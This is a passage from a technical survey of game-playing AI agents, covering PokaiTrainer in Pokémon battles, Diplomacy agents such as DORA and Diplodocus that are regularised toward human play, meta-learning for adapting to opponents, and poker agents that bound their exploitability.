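On the public ladder, PokaiTrainer used the sharpened mix, which squares each probability and rescales the squares to add up to 100%. In the example, the agent would raise its stats 69% of the time instead of 60%, and its worst result would be 49%. Sharpening gives up a little safety to avoid some weak actions. Each result in the table comes from 256 games, so the difference between 49.6% and 52.3% could be due to chance.

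The test has an important limit because the best response worked inside the agent's own model. It used the agent's shortlists and payoff tables, and it played as the agent would when choosing its four Pokémon or replacing one that had fainted. On the ladder, the shortlist omitted the human opponent's combination of actions on 36% of the turns Yu could check. The best response also relied on the agent's value network, whose estimates tend to be too optimistic early in a game.

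The 49.6% shows that PokaiTrainer solved its model of the game well, but someone could still exploit errors in the model. Similarly, an exploiter that evaluated positions with KataGo's own network would have shared its errors about rings of stones. Angliss and colleagues trained a separate exploiter against their agent, but Yu did not, so PokaiTrainer's resistance to that kind of attack is unknown.

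### PokaiTrainer against people

PokaiTrainer played three series of best-of-three matches, called sets, on Showdown's public ladder. Its opponents had an average rating of about 1310 to 1320.

| Series | Sets won–lost | Games won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| Normal search | 44–31 | 95–84 |
| Deeper search | 45–30 | 98–77 |
| Deeper search, stronger teams | 80–62 | 172–155 |

In the first two series, the agent won 59% of its sets. Its rating peaked at 1492, briefly putting it in the format's top 500, but kept returning to the 1350 to 1400 range. Showdown's estimated chance of it beating a random ladder player was 72% to 74%. The agent is a good player, but these results don't place it near the best human players.

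Deeper search helped the agent much less against people than against its normal version. With deeper search, the agent won 59.6% of its games against the normal version, but its ladder results were only slightly better than the normal version's, and chance could explain that difference. A typical decision also took 23 seconds instead of 2.7.

The agent's self-play ratings of teams were no better as a guide to human play. The "stronger teams" in the third series came from the top of a tournament the agent played against itself, yet they won a smaller share of their sets. A team that had recently won a major human tournament finished last of 32 in the agent's tournament. Yu suggests that the team's plan depends on surprising people, which has no value against an agent without human expectations. Forecasts of a metagame from simulated battles may miss such strategies for the same reason.

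If opponents learned to exploit the agent during a set, its win rate should fall from game to game. Across the three series, it won 53.4% of first games, 50.5% of second games and 61.8% of third games. A third game happens only when each side has won one, so the rise doesn't show that the agent was improving. The figures still suggest that most opponents could not find a weakness within two games.

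That is a mild test of adaptation, because the opponents didn't know they were playing a program and faced it at most three times in a set. Each professional who tested ROA-Star in StarCraft II played 20 games against it.

Yu also let people challenge the agent privately, which gave some of them more time playing against it. After each game, they received a summary of the probabilities it had calculated for its actions. The agent won 57 of 83 matches against thirteen people. Against its most frequent opponent, its wins fell from 27 in the first 36 games to 21 in the second 36. Against another regular opponent, they rose from 10 of 17 to 12 of 17. Neither change is large enough to rule out chance.

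The agent won 39 of the 52 private matches in which it used a team supplied by its opponent, compared with 18 of 31 matches with its usual teams. The challengers supplied 12 different teams, seven of which did not match any training team on all six species. The results are encouraging for search with unfamiliar teams, but they combine these seven teams with the five that did match a training team. The challengers' skill is also unknown, and two of them played more than half of the private matches.

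### One set of rules

PokaiTrainer's tests varied the teams and opponents, but all used Regulation M-B with open team sheets. Under closed sheets, the agent would also have to infer the opponent's moves, items and abilities, which Yu leaves for future work.

After a rotation, the search could calculate the effects of new moves as soon as a programmer added them to the simulator. The simulator lacks one existing ability, Illusion, and the agent forfeits games in which it appears. Other parts of the agent would adapt more slowly. The value network would still evaluate positions based on the old metagame, and the policy network might leave the best new actions off its shortlists. The agent also guesses an opponent's hidden stats from a collection of existing teams, so its guesses would be poor until players had published new teams.

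Retraining is feasible, since the self-play took about 250 GPU-hours, or roughly a day on Yu's ten GPUs. But the networks first learned from recordings of human battles under an existing rule set, and few such recordings would be available when a new rule set began. Yu did not test training from scratch or run the same agent before and after a rotation, so the immediate loss in performance and the recovery time are unknown.

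## Diplomacy: strong self-play agents among players with other conventions

PokaiTrainer's equilibrium search offers some protection against any opponent because a Pokémon battle has only two sides. Diplomacy, a board game about the European powers before the First World War, has seven players. Its rules stay fixed, so an agent can be hurt only by a change in the other players' strategies. An agent can play its part in one equilibrium perfectly and still do badly because the other six players are used to a different equilibrium.

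### Seven players who need each other

The board has 75 provinces, of which 34 are supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and the same number of units (armies and fleets). A player who captures more centres can build more units, and the first to control 18 centres wins.

Every turn, all players secretly write orders for their units, then reveal them together. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, or support another unit's hold or move, even if that unit belongs to another player. Fleets can also carry armies across water. All units are equally strong, so an attacker needs support to push out a defender. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) notes that the game's design prevents anyone from winning without help.

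In the *no-press* version, players can't send messages, so they communicate through their orders. A player might support a neighbour's unit that nobody is attacking to show goodwill.

Support works only if it matches the other player's order exactly. Suppose two allies, A and B, are attacking a third player. A can attack in the north or the south, and B can support either attack. The table gives the payoffs to A and B, in that order.

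| | B supports the north | B supports the south |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks in the north | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A attacks in the south | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The defender loses 2 if the attack succeeds, so the game is zero-sum for the three players together but not for the two allies. It is a Nash equilibrium for both allies to always choose the north, or for both to always choose the south, because neither gains by switching alone. Choosing at random is a third equilibrium, but then the allies match only half the time.

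Now suppose A learned the game among players who always choose the north, then joins a group that always chooses the south. A scores 0 every time, even though nobody has found a weakness in its strategy and it would still score 1 every time in its old group.

This can't happen in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose (π₁, σ₁) and (π₂, σ₂) are both equilibria of such a game, with value v. Policy π₁ gets at least v against any opponent, and σ₂ holds any opponent to at most v, so π₁ gets exactly v against σ₂. The players can therefore use strategies from different equilibria without loss. In the game with two allies, both lose the whole payoff if A plays its northern strategy and B plays its southern one.

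### Superhuman with two players

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games. Each turn, a policy network proposes full sets of orders for every player, and a value network estimates the results of combining them. DORA then finds an approximate equilibrium for that turn using regret matching, the procedure in the Pokémon example of attacking or raising stats. Training adjusts both networks to predict the results of this search.

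A player often has more than 10^20 possible actions, so the policy network can easily miss a good one. In one game, an agent's army was safe against all but two of the opponent's more than four million possible actions. The agent considered neither, but human players quickly found them. DORA therefore also looks for new actions during training. It changes the orders of a few neighbouring units in a promising action, and adds the best resulting action to its list if that action improves on the current mix.

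The researchers first tested DORA in a popular two-player version, France against Austria. Five leading players, including the top-ranked one, played 26 games against it after as many practice games as they wanted. DORA scored 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck in its own random choices.

An exploiter that could see the probabilities of DORA's actions still beat it in 85.8% of games. Like KataGo, DORA was better than the best people but far from unbeatable. In the seven-player game, by contrast, it did badly even against opponents who had never trained to exploit it.

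### Swapping the seats

In the seven-player game, the researchers scored each player by

(player's centres)² / (sum of every player's centres²).

The seven scores add up to 100%, so equally good players average 14.3%. Each test put one copy of an agent among six copies of another. Besides DORA, the test used three agents that had learned from human games:

- **DipNet**, which Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained to imitate people, using a new collection of more than 150,000 games.
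- **SearchBot**, which adds an equilibrium search to networks trained on human games.
- **HumanDNVI-NPU**, called the human-start agent here. It began with networks trained on human games and improved through self-play, but a fixed human-trained network kept proposing the actions during training.

The table gives the average score of the single agent.

| Single agent | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-start agents |
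|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-start agent | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0%, somewhat less than an equal share. When one SearchBot played six DORAs, it scored 1.1% and the DORAs averaged 16.5%. Each agent did worse than its opponents when it was alone, which we would not expect if one were simply better. DORA's policy was the same in both tests, so the difference in its scores comes from the agents it played against.

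A lone agent can score poorly among six others because it follows a different convention or because it is weaker. DipNet, for example, scored only 0.8% among SearchBots, although both had learned from people. Two training runs of DORA give better evidence of different conventions. The runs used the same method with different random seeds, so their agents should have been about equally strong, yet a single agent from one run scored only 7.5% or 3.2% among six from the other. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that the runs settled on different equilibria.

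Starting from human play helped, but the benefit shrank as self-play continued. Among six SearchBots, which have human habits, the agent that started from human play scored 36.3% after 50,000 training updates and 28.4% after 300,000. A version that also updated the network proposing its training actions scored only 18.6% after 300,000 updates.

### A penalty for leaving human play

One way to prevent this drift is to keep a model of human play in the agent's objective. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a search method called *piKL*. It starts with an *anchor policy* τ, a network trained to imitate people. Each player in the search then chooses the policy π that maximises

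u(π, others) − λ · D(π ‖ τ).

Here u is the player's expected score, given what the others do, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π is from human play:

D(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a) / τ(a)), summed over actions a.

D is zero if the two policies are identical. It is large if π often chooses actions that people almost never choose.

If Q(a) is the expected score after action a, the best policy plays a with probability proportional to

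τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose one action 90% of the time, with an expected score of 0.50, and another 10% of the time, with an expected score of 0.60. The strength of the penalty for departing from human play determines how often the agent chooses the more common action.

| λ | Usual human action | Better-scoring action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 23% |
| 0.01 | Under 0.1% | Over 99.9% |

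The agent mostly imitates people when λ is large and mostly maximises its score when λ is small. Even with a small λ, it takes actions that people never choose only if those actions are much better.

AlphaStar's training also penalised departures from human play, mainly to help exploration and keep its strategies varied. In Diplomacy, the search applies the penalty to all seven players, which also lets the agent calculate its expected scores on the assumption that the others will act somewhat like people. In the game with two allies, if people usually support the south, the agent would expect B to do so and would attack there.

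Jacob and colleagues found that the agent could play somewhat more like people without scoring lower. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted people's orders about as well as pure imitation did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitators. With λ = 0.001, it scored slightly more than the same search without a penalty and predicted people's orders better. DORA predicted only 29.1% of human orders.

### Diplodocus

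In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) combined the penalty with self-play to train an agent called Diplodocus.

The search draws a λ at random from several values for each player. The higher a player's λ, the more closely it follows human habits rather than concentrating on its score. The random draw reflects the variety among real players and keeps the agent from relying on blunders that only a poor imitator of humans would make. After the first turn, Diplodocus chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001, the lowest value in the search, so it can play unusual moves while expecting mostly human-like play from others.

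The researchers also used this search throughout self-play, so the value network learned the value of positions when players continue in a fairly human way. The anchor came from about 46,000 games on the website webdiplomacy.net and stayed fixed during training. The agent's score improved very little when it used the search only during play, with networks trained only to imitate people.

Of the two versions, Diplodocus-High trained with stronger penalties on average than Diplodocus-Low. In games among computer agents, the versions scored 28% and 29%, compared with 20% for a retrained human-start agent and 13% for a retrained DORA. This test probably favoured Diplodocus, because five of the eight agents in the opponent pool used the same kind of search.

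### The tournament with people

The human tournament was a fairer test. Sixty-two people, from beginners to experts, played 200 games, each with six people and one agent. Four agents were tested, and each played 50 games. The players knew that one opponent was a program but not which one. To discourage collusion, the organisers paid people by the hour rather than by results.

The fourth agent, BRBot, was trained to play the best response to an imitation of human play. The table shows the agents' results, with Elo ranks among the 43 participants (including the agents) who played at least five games. The ratings account for the opponents' strength and the country each participant played.

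| Agent | Rank | Elo | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% |

The second-ranked participant was a person who averaged 25% over 13 games. The margins in the table are one standard error, so the results don't show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The 14-point gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is much harder to attribute to chance. DORA's 13% is also close to the 11.0% it scored among six SearchBots, so testing it with agents built on human games gave a good indication of how it would do among people.

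Three experts reviewed some of the games without knowing which agent was which. One wrote that DORA seemed to misjudge what people would do, for instance by repeatedly expecting Russia not to attack. Another said DORA attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, but they disagreed about which, and one called Diplodocus-Low "very weak" because it often abandoned its own territory.

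An expert also noticed that when a player declined Diplodocus-High's preferred alliance, the agent often kept proposing it instead of looking for another partner. The agent had learned from human habits how players usually form alliances, but it was slow to react to what the players in its current game were doing.

### When human play changes

The fixed anchor keeps Diplodocus close to the conventions of the players in its data. If people adopt new conventions, the agent will still predict moves that follow the old ones. A low λ lets the agent change its own moves but does little to correct its predictions of other people's moves.

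Diplodocus may have changed how people play. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account from Markus Zijlstra, an expert who helped develop Cicero, Meta's later Diplomacy agent. After playing against Diplodocus, he began to give up home centres more readily when under attack and to push for areas that are easier to defend, such as Scandinavia. He says this helped him match the agent's results for a long time in one tournament.

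Zijlstra also describes a strategy that depends heavily on other players' habits. As Germany, Diplodocus built fleets early instead of the usual armies, which left its border with France weak. Most French players did not attack because they thought a Germany with fleets was no threat to them. If French players learned to attack, the same opening could become a serious mistake.

This is one expert's experience and doesn't show that players in general have changed. The tournament couldn't test this either, because players had little chance to study an opponent they couldn't identify. A rerun with the same agent and today's players would measure the effect directly. Researchers could then retrain the anchor on recent games to see how much of any drop in performance came from outdated data.

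Tests of Cicero are somewhat reassuring. Cicero plays the full game, with written messages, and also uses a search that keeps its play close to human play. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen games in which people marked the opponents they thought were programs. The players could reliably identify Cicero, so they could have joined forces against it, yet it won nearly every game. Its tactics may be strong enough to make up for some loss of cooperation. But its opponents were people, who probably had many of the habits in Cicero's training data.

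### Language models as the other players

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that language models can negotiate quite differently from people. An agent that relies on human conventions might therefore misread a group of language-model players.

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained a language model to play the no-press game and tested it in a pool with earlier agents, again with one against six. DipLLM averaged 23.0%, Cicero 20.8% and DORA 5.7%. All the agents played without search, so the figures understate what Cicero can do. In a separate test against six Ciceros using search, DipLLM still won more than an equal share of games.

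This population was only partly new to DipLLM. Its training data came from games that DipNet played using piKL search anchored to DipNet's imitation of people, so DipLLM had learned human conventions indirectly. Xu and colleagues also left two weaker language-model agents out of the pool. One relied on prompts alone and might have differed more from the human-based agents' conventions.

The same language model scored 9.9% among six DipNets before this training and 29.4% afterwards, so general knowledge from text was clearly not enough. But the first score could reflect poor tactics as much as unfamiliar conventions, and a test with one seat among six DipNets can't separate the two.

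*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tests general language models in the full game with messages. Each model played France in 20 matches against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly small open model. Larger models scored higher on average. But every model faced the same opponents, and the results with DORA suggest that the ranking might not hold against six people, or even six copies of another language model.

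None of these studies tested Diplodocus among general language models. Such a test would need two arrangements, one with a single Diplodocus among six language models and one with a single language model among six copies of Diplodocus. If Diplodocus did well in both, its tactics would probably be strong enough to overcome a difference in conventions. If the lone player lost in both, as with DORA and SearchBot, Diplodocus would probably need a new anchor trained on the language models' games.

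## Simulated wrestling and language-model agents: adapting to an opponent during play

Retraining Diplodocus on recent games could update what it expects of players in general, but retraining would take far longer than a match and teach the agent nothing about the players in its current game. An agent that adapts during play changes its behaviour in response to its current opponent.

An agent can adapt during play through *opponent modelling*, which means predicting something about its opponent, such as the next move or a general style. ROA-Star, for example, predicts what a StarCraft II opponent is building. But an accurate model can require more data than a match provides. *Meta-learning* lets the agent practise adapting before the match, so that it may need only a few games to adapt to a new opponent.

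### Training for the result after adapting

Meta-learning for this purpose repeats five steps:

1. Draw an opponent from a training population.
2. Play a few games against it with the current policy.
3. Adapt the policy to those games.
4. Play the same opponent again with the adapted policy.
5. Adjust the original policy so that the result of step 4 improves.

In step 3, the agent commonly adapts either by changing its network's weights or by keeping them fixed and adding a record of the earlier games to the network's input. In the second case, the network learns during training how to use the record.

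For agents that change their weights, let J_O(θ) be the expected return against opponent O of a policy with weights θ. One adaptation step gives

θ_O = θ + α · ∇J_O(θ),

where α is the size of the step. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the highest average J_O(θ). Meta-learning looks for the θ with the highest average J_O(θ_O), the return after the step.

The two aims can favour different policies. Suppose policy A wins 50% of its games against every opponent before adapting and 52% after, while policy B wins 45% before and 60% after. Ordinary training would select A, and meta-learning would select B. If adapting takes ten games, B falls half a win behind A and catches up about seven games later, so B is better only in matches longer than about 17 games.

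### Wrestling an opponent that improves every round

Al-Shedivat, Bansal and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of this idea in *Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments*. They built RoboSumo, a simulated wrestling game in which two robots try to push each other out of a ring or make the other's body touch the ground. The three types of robot, Ant, Bug and Spider, have four, six and eight legs. The researchers made Ant and Spider heavier until each type won about half its games against the others.

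Each match had 100 rounds of three games. The opponent had learned by self-play beforehand, and the researchers had saved a copy of it after every training iteration. In each round, the agent faced the next copy, so its opponent kept getting better. The agent had never met this opponent in training and could adapt only from the games in the match.

The researchers changed the training steps to suit an opponent that improves. They had the agent adapt using games against one version of the opponent, then scored it against the next version, so it had to learn updates that anticipated how the opponent would change.

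They compared meta-learning with three alternatives. One agent didn't adapt. Another, RL², had a network with a memory that it kept from game to game. The third used *tracking*, meaning it continued ordinary reinforcement learning during the match. The table shows how often the adapting agents won in the last 25 rounds.

| Agent against opponent | RL² | Tracking | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
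| Ant against Ant | 24.9% | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| Ant against Bug | 21.0% | 15.6% | 34.6% |
| Ant against Spider | 24.8% | 27.6% | 35.1% |
| Bug against Ant | 33.5% | 26.6% | 39.5% |
| Bug against Bug | 28.6% | 21.2% | 43.7% |
| Bug against Spider | 45.8% | 42.6% | 52.0% |
| Spider against Ant | 40.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% |
| Spider against Bug | 38.4% | 43.9% | 48.4% |
| Spider against Spider | 33.9% | 42.2% | 46.7% |

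Meta-learning did best in eight of the nine pairings. Most of the margins of error are between 5 and 10 points, so chance could explain several of the individual gaps, but it is less likely to explain the whole pattern. Rounds could end in a draw, so an agent with a win rate below 50% didn't necessarily lose most of its rounds.

The meta-learner's advantage over tracking depended on having little data. When Al-Shedivat and colleagues raised the number of games per round above 50, agents using tracking learned to compete with the improving opponents. The meta-learner's results hardly changed, because it always took just three update steps from the same starting weights.

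The opponent in these matches improved on a fixed schedule, whatever the agent did. In a separate tournament among 105 trained agents, opponents could adapt to each other over 100 rounds. Agents trained by meta-learning got the highest ratings for each type of robot and network, so meta-learning also helped against opponents that could adapt in response.

The researchers also tested a change in the game itself, with no opponent. A six-legged robot had to keep walking while two of its legs gradually lost all their power over seven episodes. The meta-learner started out worse than the other agents but was clearly better by the sixth episode, even with pairs of legs that had never failed in training. The robot could prepare for this content shift because every shift followed the same pattern, whereas a game patch seldom resembles the previous one so closely.

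### When the opponent changes too fast

Meta-learning of this kind relies on games against the current opponent containing useful information about the next one. To test how much change the method could handle, the researchers trained an agent against an opponent that took between one and ten update steps per training iteration. The agent reached a non-negative reward by the end of training only when the opponent took four or fewer steps. They ran each setting 15 times, so a single unlucky run doesn't explain the failure against faster-changing opponents.

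This experiment used only Ants with simple networks that had no memory, so four is not a general limit. But many strategy shifts in real games are abrupt. A player who has lost to an agent twice may switch to a completely different opening without having shown any sign of it in the first two games.

The method also relied on frequent rewards. Even during test matches, the agents received extra reward for moving towards the opponent and for staying near the centre of the ring. Al-Shedivat and colleagues think the method is unlikely to work when rewards are rare, as in a card game that scores only the final result.

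### Generating opponents worth practising against

An agent can learn to adapt only to the kinds of differences it meets in training. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *L2E*, therefore generated training opponents automatically. Their method, Learning to Exploit, keeps a base policy that adapts to each new opponent in a few update steps. It creates two kinds of opponent for the base policy:

- **Hard opponents.** The base policy adapts to the opponent, and the opponent then trains to beat the adapted version. The result is an opponent that is difficult to exploit even after the agent has adjusted to it.
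- **Varied opponents.** Each new opponent earns reward for winning and also for producing games that differ from those of the most similar earlier opponent.

AlphaStar's exploiters looked for weaknesses in how an agent plays, while these hard opponents look for weaknesses in how it adapts.

The researchers tested the method in Leduc, a miniature poker game, and allowed three update steps against each opponent. The table compares its average return with those of two alternatives. One is MAML, a general meta-learning method, which they trained on hand-specified or randomly generated opponents. The other builds an explicit model of the opponent and trains a best response to it.

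| Opponent | Learning to Exploit | MAML | Explicit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plays at random | 0.42 | 1.27 | 0.30 |
| Always calls | 1.34 | −0.23 | −0.01 |
| Plays by the strength of its hand | 0.38 | −1.42 | −0.13 |
| Approximate Nash equilibrium | −0.03 | −0.77 | −0.36 |
| Sees both players' cards | −1.15 | −2.93 | −1.82 |

Learning to Exploit did best against every opponent except the random one. Its result of −0.03 against the equilibrium player is about as good as possible, because such a player has almost no weaknesses to exploit. MAML did better against the random player, possibly because it had trained on randomly generated opponents.

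In a version of Leduc with 24 cards instead of six, Learning to Exploit had the highest average return against all four test opponents. In a small grid soccer game, it adapted to both an aggressive and a defensive opponent. An agent without this preparation did well against the defensive opponent but lost many points to the aggressive one.

All these test opponents were fixed, and most were simple. Wu and colleagues did not let an opponent respond to the agent's adaptation.

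### Language-model agents that write themselves advice

A language model can adapt without any change to its weights, because it can read about earlier games in its prompt. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to do this. The agent plays three games against the same opponent without being told the opponent's type. After each game, it writes a short reflection on its mistakes and a plan for the next game, which are added to its prompt.

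Training rewards the agent for improving from game to game. If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are the results of the three games, the agent receives R₁ after the first, R₂ − R₁ after the second and R₃ − R₂ after the third. Before discounting, these rewards add up to R₃, so losing the first game does not reduce the total if the agent uses that loss to win the last one.

In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the training opponents were a tree search, players with a preferred pattern of moves and a random player. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, they were conservative, aggressive and intermediate players. The table gives the success rates against opponents like those in training.

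| Method | Noughts and crosses | Kuhn poker |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection without training | 24.2% | 64.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (GiGPO) | 41.4% | 65.6% |
| Earlier meta-learning method (LaMer) | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| MAGE | 67.2% | 65.6% |

We can learn little about adaptation from the Kuhn poker results, since an untrained model came within a point of the best score. The noughts and crosses results are more informative, but the researchers measured success as the chance of winning at least one of the first k games, which rises with k even if the agent learns nothing. For example, an agent with a 31% chance of winning each game, independent of the others, would win at least one of three about 67% of the time.

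Yang and colleagues also varied the training opponents. An agent trained against only one opponent did slightly better than MAGE against the tree search used in the main test, but MAGE reached 100% success sooner against a stronger tree search. Success against the stronger search meant a draw, because a player who makes no mistakes can't lose at noughts and crosses. Training against many opponents therefore made the agent slightly weaker against a familiar opponent but faster to adjust to an unfamiliar one.

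The mix of training opponents also seemed to matter. The agent scored 67.2% when half its training games were against tree search and half against pattern or random players, and 57.8% when the mix was skewed towards players with preferred patterns. The researchers credit the variety of the balanced mix, but it also gave the agent more practice against tree-search players, and the main test opponent was one. The scores are all consistent with 128 test runs each, in which case the nine-point gap could still be chance.

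Each opponent kept the same strategy for all three games, so MAGE's results concern identifying an unknown opponent and don't show whether it can notice that a known one has changed. Misidentifying an opponent can also hurt an agent's play, as when Metamon played Pokémon against people as if they were copies of itself.

### How an opponent can mislead an adaptive agent

In rock-paper-scissors, the Nash equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) points out that if an opponent has played rock in each of the first thousand games, it seems sensible to play paper more often. The table shows the gains and risks of doing so, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss.

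| Rock, paper, scissors | Against constant rock | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/6, 2/3, 1/6 | +0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| 0, 1, 0 | +1 | −1 |

In rock-paper-scissors, any mix of moves that profits against an opponent who always plays rock can lose to some other strategy. For example, an agent that always plays paper wins every game until its opponent switches to scissors, and then it loses every game.

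An opponent can create this situation deliberately. Suppose an agent plays the equal mix for ten games and then the best response to the average of everything it has seen. The opponent plays rock ten times, breaking even on average, and then switches to scissors. The average is still mostly rock, so the agent plays paper and loses the next five games. By the time the agent changes to rock, the opponent can have switched to paper. An agent that kept playing the equal mix would have broken even on average throughout.

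The strategies in the second and third rows of the table play paper equally often, but the third gains more and risks less. The second plays paper half the time and the equal mix otherwise. The third takes its extra paper entirely from scissors, which loses to rock, and keeps its rock, which beats scissors if the opponent switches to it. An agent's gain and risk therefore depend on how it departs from equilibrium as well as how far.

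### Putting a limit on the loss

*Safe exploitation* means trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while limiting what the agent can lose. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines the strict form, in which the agent must get at least the value of the game in expectation.

In rock-paper-scissors, this rule forbids any exploitation. The equal mix only breaks even on average, even against a player who always plays rock, so the agent never builds up expected winnings to risk. Poker allows some exploitation because a player who folds the best possible hand loses money even to an equilibrium player, and the agent can risk what it has already gained from such mistakes.

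A looser rule gives the agent a budget for losses. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, allow a strategy only if its exploitability is at most ε, a limit the user chooses. Their agent adapts between hands of poker in four steps:

1. It counts the opponent's actions in similar situations and compares them with equilibrium play. It acts only on differences that are too large to put down to chance.
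2. It builds a cautious model of the opponent, using the smallest differences that fit the data.
3. It solves a modified game in which the opponent follows this model with probability p and otherwise plays freely. With p = 0 the solution is an equilibrium, and a higher p exploits the model more.
4. It calculates the exploitability of the solution exactly. If the result is over budget, the agent discards the strategy and tries a lower p.

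In rock-paper-scissors, with a model that always plays rock and p = 0.5, step 3 gives the third row of the table.

Let π_t be the agent's strategy in hand t, let B(π_t) be its exploitability, and let v be the value of the game. The guarantee is that for every opponent strategy σ,

u(π_t, σ) ≥ v − B(π_t) ≥ v − ε.

The first inequality is the definition of exploitability, and the second holds because the agent never plays a strategy that exceeds the budget. Neither includes the model of the opponent, so if the opponent misleads the agent, the agent may miss out on winnings, but its expected loss still can't exceed ε per hand, even if the opponent knows its strategy. Actual results can be worse through bad luck with the cards.

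In Leduc, the agent played 800 hands against each of 24 scripted opponents, with its exploitability limited to 0.15 chips per hand. By the end it was gaining 0.209 chips per hand over equilibrium play, while a best response with full knowledge of each opponent would have gained 1.169. The limit explains only part of that gap. A simpler agent with no limit, which played a best response to the same kind of opponent model half the time, gained just 0.227, and its exploitability reached 2.04 chips per hand. Both agents profited from only 13 of the 24 opponents.

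One obstacle was that an opponent's deviations from equilibrium took many hands to detect when they were small and spread throughout its play. The agent with the budget had begun to exploit one of 12 such opponents by 800 hands and seven by 5,000.

The guarantee is hard to extend to large games because step 4 needs an exact best response. This can be computed in Leduc, where there are only 288 distinct situations in which a player must act. In StarCraft II or Pokémon, researchers would have to train an exploiter instead, which would give only a lower bound on exploitability, and the guarantee requires an upper bound. The guarantee also covers only one version of the game, so the agent would need new calculations after a patch, just as OpenAI Five needed more training.

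Another problem is that in large games even the starting strategy is only an approximate equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini propose measuring safety against the worst result already possible with this strategy, instead of the true value of the game. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that the traditional standard is too strict when ordinary strategies are exploitable anyway.

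An agent can avoid relying too heavily on its opponent model even when exact calculation is impossible. In *Safe adaptation in multiagent competition*, Shen and How (2022) studied simulated robots whose bodies are each controlled by two agents, which move different parts and try to pull the body in opposite directions. Their agent trains against a model of its current opponent, which they keep close to a group of five opponents from earlier training. While the agent adapts, another agent trains to beat it. They report that the adapting agent adjusted to its opponent and remained difficult to exploit, though without a formal guarantee.

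### Opponents that change strategy during a match

Public ladders are poor places to test this kind of adaptation because their matches are short, like PokaiTrainer's best-of-three sets. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 instead deliberately made the opponent change.

Li and Huang tested their poker agent against three such opponents. One deliberately played badly until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to a best response. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand to it, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25. Another opponent calculated a new best response whenever the agent changed its strategy. The system lost 1.79 chips per hand to it without a budget, 128 times as much as with one.

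The third opponent played an equilibrium for 400 hands and then began to make large mistakes. The agent was slow to detect the change and kept to equilibrium play, which was safe but missed the chance to profit. Long records make an agent harder to fool, but they also delay its response to a real change.

Language-model agents face the same choice. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes negotiating agents that predict an opponent from its average past behaviour, as if the opponent never changed. The researchers prove that such an agent can still adapt to an opponent whose strategy varies. But an average over many old games may be slow to reflect new ones, as in the rock-paper-scissors example.

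In the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses whether to cooperate with or betray the other, and a player scores highest by betraying an opponent who cooperates. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) had language models play the game repeatedly and changed the opponent's strategy partway through. The models detected the change within a few rounds and adjusted. This is a fairly easy test, because the opponent has only two actions and its new strategy was not designed to exploit the model.

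A changing opponent also makes it harder to judge which of an agent's strategies work. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026) considers opponents that learn from each use of a strategy, so that its past wins overstate its chance of winning the next game. A strategy that won nine of ten practice games may be useless if the opponent learned to counter it in the tenth. The aim is to find methods that choose a strategy within a limited number of practice games, or decline to choose if none still looks good enough.

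The same paper gives an example of a safer way to adapt. Between sessions of a 120,000-hand match, the poker program Libratus calculated new responses to the bet sizes its opponents had used most. This filled gaps in its own strategy, which is less risky than relying on opponents to repeat their mistakes.

A test outside competitive games suggests that language-model agents still struggle to replace what they have learned. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, gave agents a series of trading tasks and let them save notes or skills between tasks. The relationship the agents had learned changed after the third task, and they had two more tasks to notice the change. None of the nine methods adapted reliably. The method that improved most after both tasks did worst in a separate test on new tasks where the old relationship still held.
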